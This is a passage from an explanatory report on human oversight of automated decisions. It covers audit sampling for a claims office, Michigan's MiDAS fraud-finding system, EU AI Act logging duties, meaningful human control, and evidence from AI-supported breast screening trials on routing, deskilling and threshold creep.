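The shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of claims checked works only when the auditors find no errors. At the office's actual error rate of 1%, auditors checking 300 claims would find three errors on average. From that result they would estimate a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%, or about 200 errors a month.

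Ruling out rarer errors takes a much larger sample.

| Error rate to rule out | Errors a month at that rate | Claims to check, all correct | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 300 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 40 | 600 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 0.01% | Fewer than 1 | 30,000 | 5,000 |

The office can combine several months of checks, so 300 a month would give 3,000 in ten months. The result is an average for the whole period, which is a poor guide to the present if the software or the mix of claims has changed.

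A monthly audit is better at detecting sudden deterioration. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 errors instead of three. An office that investigated whenever it found eight or more errors would catch the increase in any given month about 98% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in about 1% of normal months.

This assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 60%, as the office's reviewers do, finding no errors in a sample of 300 rules out only error rates above about 1.7%, or 133 errors a month. If they catch 15%, it rules out only rates above 6.7%, or more than 500 errors a month. Auditors should therefore decide each claim from the evidence before they see what the software did, as in the test before launch.

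#### Sampling some claims more heavily

A simple random sample includes few members of small groups. In the earlier example, 400 of the automatic claims came from people writing in a second language, and the software got 10.5% of them wrong, compared with 0.5% of the rest. A sample of 300 would include about 15 of these claims, with one or two errors among them, too few to reveal the difference.

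The office could instead check 150 claims from each group. It might find 16 errors among the second-language claims and one among the others. To estimate the overall error rate, it would need to weight each group by its share of the automatic decisions, because second-language claims make up half of the sample but only 5% of those decisions. This gives 0.05 × 10.7% + 0.95 × 0.7%, or about 1.2%, whereas dividing 17 errors by 300 claims would give 5.7%.

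Expensive claims also deserve extra checks. If 100 of the 8,000 claims were for more than 10,000 dollars, a simple random sample of 300 would include about four of them. The office could instead check all 100 and choose 200 of the others at random. Auditors may also look into claims that seem suspicious, and will probably find more errors that way. But the office has to leave those checks out of its estimate of the overall error rate.

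### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and collect money from them, often with no human decision in between. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan) describes how the system worked.

MiDAS compared claimants' records with what employers reported. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, was found to have committed fraud. So were people who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also stated that they hadn't intentionally given false information. The software followed fixed rules called logic trees and had no way to determine intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

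The system then demanded repayment, interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

#### How the errors came to light

Appeals offered little protection. One claimant, Grant Bauserman, protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). The agency later accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and hadn't misled anyone, and returned the money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, said he missed the notices because the agency sent them to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended.

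People outside the agency pressed for an investigation. Michigan Public (2015) reported that two professors had sent their concerns to the US Department of Labor. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and claimants sued. The state then reviewed 22,427 cases and found that 20,965 (93%) weren't fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). Congressman Sander Levin called for a review of the rest.

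The state fund that received fraud penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). An increase that large needed an explanation, although no one could tell from the total whether the agency was catching more fraud or accusing more innocent people.

#### What the full review found

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed.

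| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Number reversed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

Together these make about 44,000 reversals, or 70%, which matches the totals in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from the same period, and an agency that relied on them to find its mistakes would have missed all 44,000.

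Many accounts of MiDAS give its error rate as 93%, but that figure comes from the first, partial review, which was large but not a random sample, so the rate may not hold for other cases. If those 22,427 cases were all among the 40,195, the agency reversed only about 74% of the others.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The 85% and 44% therefore measure wrong accusations of fraud, which carried the heavy penalties.

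We can't tell whether investigators halved the error rate, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random and they may have received different kinds of case. Staff could also apply the same logic trees as the computer and so repeat its mistakes. A consulting company had recommended that examiners review the system's proposed decisions but need a manager's approval to disagree, which would have made agreeing the easier choice.

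One faulty rule, wage averaging, explains much of the 44%. Partway through its review of cases with some staff involvement, the agency had reversed 47.5% of them. It attributed 72% of those reversals to wage averaging, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job, spreading the wages evenly across the quarter made it look as if they had earned about $460 a week while claiming benefits.

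A small random audit would have exposed the problem. Of 20 fraud findings the computer made alone, about 17 would have been wrong by the standard the agency used in 2017. But the auditors would have had to check whether each person had committed fraud. If they had checked only whether MiDAS followed its logic trees, most of the findings would have passed.

#### What the records could establish

MiDAS recorded who or what took each step, and the word "batch" next to a step meant that the software had taken it automatically. An agency witness who had reviewed one plaintiff's file concluded that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the judge noted that "batch" appeared beside the decisive steps, which had happened within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

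The records were less useful for judging people's work. They showed a staff member's involvement only if that person had edited the file, so someone who read it carefully and agreed with the computer left no evidence of the review.

Auditors also need to know what information the software had. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, of a data-import fault that often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed. In the agency's interim review, 7.5% of the reversals involved information that the agency received only after the original decision. A saved copy of the input would show which findings were wrong on the evidence available at the time.

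Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified. Claimants in the class action waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, but it doesn't specify most of what they must contain. *Article 12* of the Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and major changes, and let the maker and user monitor how the system works.

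Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified it. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't expressly require logs to record a threshold, a route or a reviewer's name.

Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires makers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. Six months would have been too short in Michigan, where the first review results came out more than a year after the last automatic findings.

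These duties start on the same dates as the Act's oversight rules, in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Older systems are mostly exempt, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Technical standards should eventually provide more detail. According to VDE, the draft European standard EN 18229-1 covers how to choose which events to log and what users need to monitor. It was awaiting approval in late September 2026, and a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage.

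### Privacy, volume and attention

A complete record of an insurance claim may contain medical reports, bank details and photographs of someone's home. Keeping these for years helps an auditor but increases the damage from a leak. Zhao recommends that the second, independent record hold only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on who can see it and how long it is kept. For most of the office's payments, the claim number, amount, account and time would be enough. Detailed records of what reviewers open and how long they take are also a form of workplace surveillance, so the office should tell its staff what it collects and why.

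Large logs are a problem mainly because people have to read them. If each claim generated 50 entries, the office would accumulate 500,000 a month. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* suggests ordinary logs for low-risk actions and fuller, tamper-evident records for high-risk ones. The office can reduce detail this way as long as it keeps a routing entry for every claim. Without those entries, low-risk claims would drop out of the random audit.

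Even a perfect log can't prove that a reviewer paid attention. It can show that somebody using a particular account clicked "approve" after having the file open for six minutes, but that person may have spent most of the time doing something else. Very short review times are more informative, because nobody can properly read a 40-page file in four seconds.

In a UK government survey cited in ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. Logs could confirm that people at these organisations opened the files and gave an answer. To find out whether those people would have noticed a mistake, the organisations would need planted test cases or a second, independent review of the same files.

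## Whether automating confident cases weakens or strengthens human control

Each month the claims office's software settles 8,000 claims that no person reads. The office has given up control of these claims if control means deciding each case, but it may still have control if that means choosing the rule that decides them, checking the results and changing the rule when it goes wrong.

A person can control individual cases without controlling how the system handles them, and vice versa. A reviewer who approves 10,000 claims a month decides every case, but rarely changes the software's proposals and may have no say in how it produces them. The manager who sets the threshold may never open a claim, yet one change to the threshold can affect hundreds of people.

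### Control over cases and control over the rule

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) worked out what the second kind of control requires. They began with autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" but had no detailed account of what it meant. Some scholars held that a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can control an outcome from far away and well in advance, while someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but does not control the outcome.

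Their first condition, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. If those facts had been different, the system would have acted differently. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It labelled new photographs correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

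Claims software could have the same fault. Suppose it approves spoiled-food claims because they arrive on a form whose users happen to be mostly honest. The error rate in the top band could stay at 1%, and a random audit would find nothing unusual until dishonest customers discovered the form. To test for this, the office could copy an old claim, change one fact such as the length of Laura's power cut, and see whether the software's proposal changes.

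The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs, runs or uses the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets the condition, even though nobody intends misuse. At the claims office, the supplier's engineers might know that the score is unreliable on handwritten forms but assume that the office checks those forms. The manager who chose 0.95 might accept responsibility for the results without knowing about the problem.

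Full review can fail these conditions too. If reviewers catch 15% of errors, most of the wrong proposals still take effect. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues more generally that involving a person doesn't guarantee effective control, particularly when a system works faster and on a larger scale than people can.

A system can meet both conditions and still be unfair. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. An insurer that tuned its software to refuse valid claims would have control in the same sense. The conditions are also hard to turn into a design. *Meaningful human control* (2021) pointed out that nobody had yet described the general properties a system needs to satisfy them.

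Some people object to automated decisions on principle. The Holy See, for example, has argued that machines should never control life and death, however advanced they are. Less is at stake in an insurance claim, but a claimant may still want a person to decide it, even if software would make fewer errors.

### How much better the reviewers have to get

The argument for automation is that fewer errors take effect. With the threshold at 0.95, about 222 of the month's 435 errors take effect, compared with about 370 when people review every claim.

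This result depends on how much the catch rate improves when reviewers have fewer claims. Let *k*₁ be their catch rate when they read everything and *k*₂ their catch rate when they read only the 2,000 claims below the threshold. They stop *k*₁ × 435 errors in the first arrangement and *k*₂ × 355 in the second. The threshold leaves fewer errors when

*k*₂ × 355 > *k*₁ × 435, or equivalently *k*₂ / *k*₁ > 435/355, which is about 1.23.

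Reviewers who catch 15% of errors under full review would therefore need to catch only about 18.4% in the smaller queue. The office has assumed they catch 60%, four times the rate under full review.

The break-even factor is 1 divided by the share of errors sent to people, so it also depends on the confidence score used to route cases.

| Situation | Errors in the reviewers' queue | Break-even factor | Catch rate needed if full review catches 15% |
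|---|---|---|---|
| The office's usual month | 355 of 435 | 1.23 | 18.4% |
| The top band's error rate rises to 5% | 355 of 755 | 2.13 | 31.9% |
| The score ranks claims no better than chance | 87 of 435 | 5 | 75% |

In the last row, even reviewers who caught 60% of the errors in their queue would stop fewer errors than under full review. An office that hasn't tested its score can't tell which row applies to it.

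The calculation also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. The 2,000 claims include 1,645 correct proposals. If reviewers wrongly changed 9% of these, they would add about 148 errors, which would cancel the whole advantage over full review if full review added none.

### When errors are less rare

Reviewers with fewer claims have more time for each one. They also meet errors more often, since 17.75% of the proposals in the smaller queue are wrong, compared with 4.35% of all proposals. Psychologists have found that people often miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, this problem affects trained radiologists and airport screeners and is hard to reduce.

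Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a working hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in one session and missed only 12%. They knew the second session was an experiment, so rarity wasn't the only difference. But Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists would, if anything, have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

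The catch rate rose from 70% to 88%, a factor of 1.26, which is just above the office's break-even point. But that improvement required a fiftyfold increase in the share of cancers, and the share of errors in the office's queue only quadruples. Without the extra time, more frequent errors would probably not raise the office's catch rate enough to break even.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change consistently. It is therefore misleading to say that more common errors are easier to spot. Few of the studies tested rates above 10%, so they provide little evidence about a change from 4% to 18%. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign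 of publication bias. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

When people need less evidence to raise an alarm, they also raise more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists assess 758 mammograms without telling them that half showed cancer. In the original screening, radiologists had detected 61% of these cancers and recalled 6 of the 379 healthy women for further tests. The study radiologists, working without AI, detected 81% but would have recalled 124 healthy women. They didn't have the women's earlier scans, which may explain part of the difference. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues warn that sending radiologists mainly high-risk scans will have a similar effect. The claims office should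 therefore expect its reviewers to catch more errors after it introduces the threshold, but also to wrongly change more correct proposals.

The mix of cases in the queue can affect people in another way. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed that methods for learning to defer send people a disproportionate share of the rarer kind of case. They then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each. Participants with a very one-sided queue were less accurate on the more common kind of galaxy than those with a more balanced queue. A long run of the same answer may have made those with the one-sided queue doubt their judgement, though this explanation comes from exploratory analysis. If nearly all the office's doubtful claims deserved refusal, its reviewers might start approving a few because so many refusals in a row seemed wrong.

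### Breast screening with one reader or none

Breast screening provides better evidence because researchers have tested routing on large numbers of real patients. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system scored each scan and sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to ecancer. It also gave the radiologists detection support.

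Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading without AI. They later excluded 19. The main results appeared in January 2026 in a paper by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?*

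| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The researchers chose this outcome because finding more cancers at screening is less useful if just as many dangerous ones appear later. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the researchers had decided in advance to accept anything up to 1.20. The trial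 ruled out a large increase in interval cancers but didn't establish a reduction. It also didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

MASAI is good evidence that routing can move people's attention from easy cases to hard ones without making results worse. But a radiologist still read every scan. Gommers described the arrangement to HealthDay as a radiologist reading with support from AI. The trial didn't test letting software settle cases alone, as the office does with 8,000 claims. It also can't separate the effect of routing from that of the detection support.

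#### Scans that no radiologist reads

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* notes that more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. Leaving some unread could therefore save radiologists a lot of work. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this on 31,301 women. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, AI gave each scan a risk category from 1 to 10 and labelled categories 1 to 7 normal. Two radiologists, with AI support, read only the rest. Every scan also went through ordinary double reading without AI, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same women.

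| | Double reading of every scan | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scans left unread | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed and missed 24 that standard reading found. Of those 24, 11 were in scans the AI strategy left unread, or about one in every 1,800 unread scans. The relative rise in recalls was 14.8%, well above the researchers' 5% margin. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recalls met the target, but that doesn't fit these figures.

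About 2.1% of the scans that radiologists read under the AI strategy showed a cancer that one of the strategies found, compared with 0.8% of all scans. The research on rare targets would predict more detections and more recalls in a queue where cancer is more common, but the AI support could also explain both increases.

The 11 missed cancers are a minimum, because cancers that both strategies missed would appear only later, and the trial couldn't compare the strategies on interval cancers. We know about those 11 only because radiologists read all the "unread" scans for the comparison, and a programme that adopted the AI strategy would no longer have that information. At the trial's rate, a random sample of 300 unread scans would contain no such cancer about 85% of the time, so a programme would need to sample thousands. It could also follow up interval cancers, but the claims office has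 no comparable way to learn about overpayments.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies published up to the end of 2025, before the AITIC results. It concluded that the evidence supported using AI for triage and as a second reader, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. Because accuracy varied widely between studies, it recommends testing a system locally before use. AITIC strengthens the case for leaving scans unread by radiologists, but it covered only one screening unit.

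Software has also cleared chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that, across publications, software handled an average of 42.3% of images alone, with an average sensitivity of 97.8%. The share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, largely because some studies used ordinary populations and others used groups with more disease.

Software may also fail to score some cases. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study in Aberdeen, reports that a computer fault kept 4,992 women's images from reaching the AI. The AI did not read another 1,260 examinations because of its exclusion criteria. A programme that leaves low-risk scans without human review has to make sure that a missing score never counts as a low one.

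### What people lose along with the easy cases

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which is often harder. They also expect people to take over when the machine fails, even though automation has taken away the practice that would have prepared them. The claims office does something similar when it keeps routine claims from its reviewers but relies on them to recognise when the software mishandles those claims.

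#### Skills that fade or never develop

A 2025 colonoscopy study provides the most direct evidence of lost skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after AI became routine, doctors working without it found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before. Because the study compared results before and after, a change in patients or working conditions could also explain the drop, and the review treats the finding as a reason for further research. In a separate randomised trial, doctors who used AI found adenomas in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. Lost skill would therefore matter most when the AI was unavailable or wrong.

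The colonoscopy AI assisted doctors with their cases and didn't settle any alone. Reviewers who judge 2,000 difficult claims from the evidence might keep their skills better than reviewers who approve AI suggestions on 10,000. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Natali, Marconi and colleagues' systematic review, *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025), found 22 publications, mostly interviews, reviews and opinion pieces, and reported that conclusive evidence was limited.

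The reply also doesn't help new staff. Natali and colleagues distinguish losing a skill from never acquiring it. Trainee doctors learn by working on progressively harder cases under supervision, but a new claims reviewer whose queue contains only doubtful claims has no easy ones to start with. Even experienced reviewers may forget what an ordinary invoice looks like if they only see suspicious ones.

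The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) proposes that people regularly practice without the system, as pilots must without autopilot. It is an opinion piece and offers no trial showing that such practice preserves people's ability to oversee AI. Still, the office could try it with little extra work by mixing the 300 claims of its monthly random audit into the reviewers' queue and hiding all proposals until the reviewer has decided. The audit would then also serve as practice on ordinary claims. The share of wrong proposals in the queue would fall only from 17.75% to about 15.6%, so reviewers would still see errors often.

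Hiding proposals can also cause errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians who didn't receive the AI's prediction in cases where it was mostly wrong. Withholding these predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where clinicians missed conditions that patients had. The office should therefore check whether its reviewers miss different errors when they work without a proposal.

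#### The same error many times

Unlike people, whose mistakes vary, software can repeat one mistake in every similar case. Suppose an update makes the claims software misread a hail clause, producing 40 wrong decisions a month in the top band. If reviewers read every claim and had an independent 15% chance of noticing each error, they would stop about six a month and have a 99.8% chance of stopping at least one. With the threshold in place, a random monthly audit of 300 claims would have about a 78% chance of including at least one of these errors in the first month and about a 95% chance within two months, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

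Full review might therefore give an earlier warning, even though it stops few errors. That advantage shrinks if the reviewers all rely on the same misleading summary, because they may all miss the mistake. The warning also depends on somebody noticing that six corrections by different people have a common cause.

Defenders of automation can reply that a repeated error is easier to repair, since the office can search its records for every affected claim and correct them together. Michigan's MiDAS partly supports this. The agency found and reversed about 44,000 wrongful fraud findings, but only after it had punished people for them.

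#### Thresholds that creep

A manager can weaken review without deciding to abolish it. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who check an AI system's drafts. In a busy queue, each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so the best policy in the model is to check only drafts above a certain level of risk. That level rises as the queue grows, even if more of the drafts are risky. The model shows how a busy queue could weaken review, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real organisations.

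Suppose the claims manager lowers the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 after a storm. Another 750 claims a month go through automatically, and the system's proposals are wrong for 8% of them. The manager immediately sees that the office saves 7,500 euros in reviewing costs. But about 36 errors that reviewers would have stopped now go unnoticed and do 10,800 euros of damage. When the storm work ends, the manager has no obvious reason to raise the threshold again.

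Each increase in the share of cases automated can do more harm than the last. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes an analysis of what would happen if radiologists stopped reading the mammograms with the lowest AI scores. Leaving the lowest 60% unread would have missed none of the cancers found at screening. Leaving 70% unread would have missed 0.3%, and 80% would have missed 2.6%. A manager who saw good results at 60% and 70% could easily expect 80% to be just as safe.

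Users can also turn their own approvals into automatic rules, as nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had done for shell commands by June 2026. Control can weaken even when a person chose every rule, because a system may respond perfectly to someone's immediate reasons, such as getting rid of a prompt, but not to longer-term ones, such as keeping their files safe. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on this distinction, which comes from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio.

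The office could prevent this creep with a software checkpoint that blocks any lowering of the threshold without a second person's approval and a test on recent claims. The checkpoint could also restore the old value automatically after a month. It can enforce this procedure, but it's less certain that the second person would resist pressure to approve, so the office could give the job to someone whose budget doesn't benefit from fewer reviews.

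### Keeping control of the rule

Whoever can change the threshold has much of the control that the reviewers give up. If the supplier sets it and the office can't inspect it, the office has lost both kinds of control over the automated claims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. The supplier would therefore need to show the office the scores, the threshold and the test results, and let the office change the threshold or turn automation off.

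The office can also limit which kinds of claim the threshold applies to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control in a separate lane, where it never meets them. Similarly, the office could automate only small food claims until it has evidence that the software handles other kinds well.

The number of errors that take effect then depends on how the office uses the time that automation saves. Reading 10,000 claims at two minutes each takes about 333 hours, enough to spend ten minutes on each of 2,000 claims. If the office instead cut reviewing hours by 80%, each reviewed claim would still get two minutes, and the catch rate might stay near 15%. Reviewers would then stop 53 errors, and 382 would take effect, slightly more than under full review.

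Organisations may not spend the saved time on reviewing harder cases. Gommers told HealthDay that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks and might shorten waiting times. That may well be good for patients, but it doesn't give radiologists more time to study difficult scans. Better accuracy doesn't always require more time, though. In the fact-checking experiment, accuracy rose while people spent less time overall, because software took over the statements on which people did worse.

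The office also has to sample the automated claims and be able to reverse the decisions. Without sampling, it would depend on complaints to find errors, and if it couldn't reverse decisions, sampling would only show how much harm it had done. It could do both by holding automatic refusals for a week while auditors check some of them. If the auditors found a misread clause, people could still change every affected refusal before it took effect, but all claimants who were refused, including those refused correctly, would wait longer for an answer.

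Reversing a decision doesn't always undo the harm. If a radiologist finds a cancer on a scan that went unread for a year, they can correct the record and start treatment, but the cancer has had a year to grow. A screening programme therefore needs much stronger evidence before it stops reading scans than an insurer needs before it automates small food claims.
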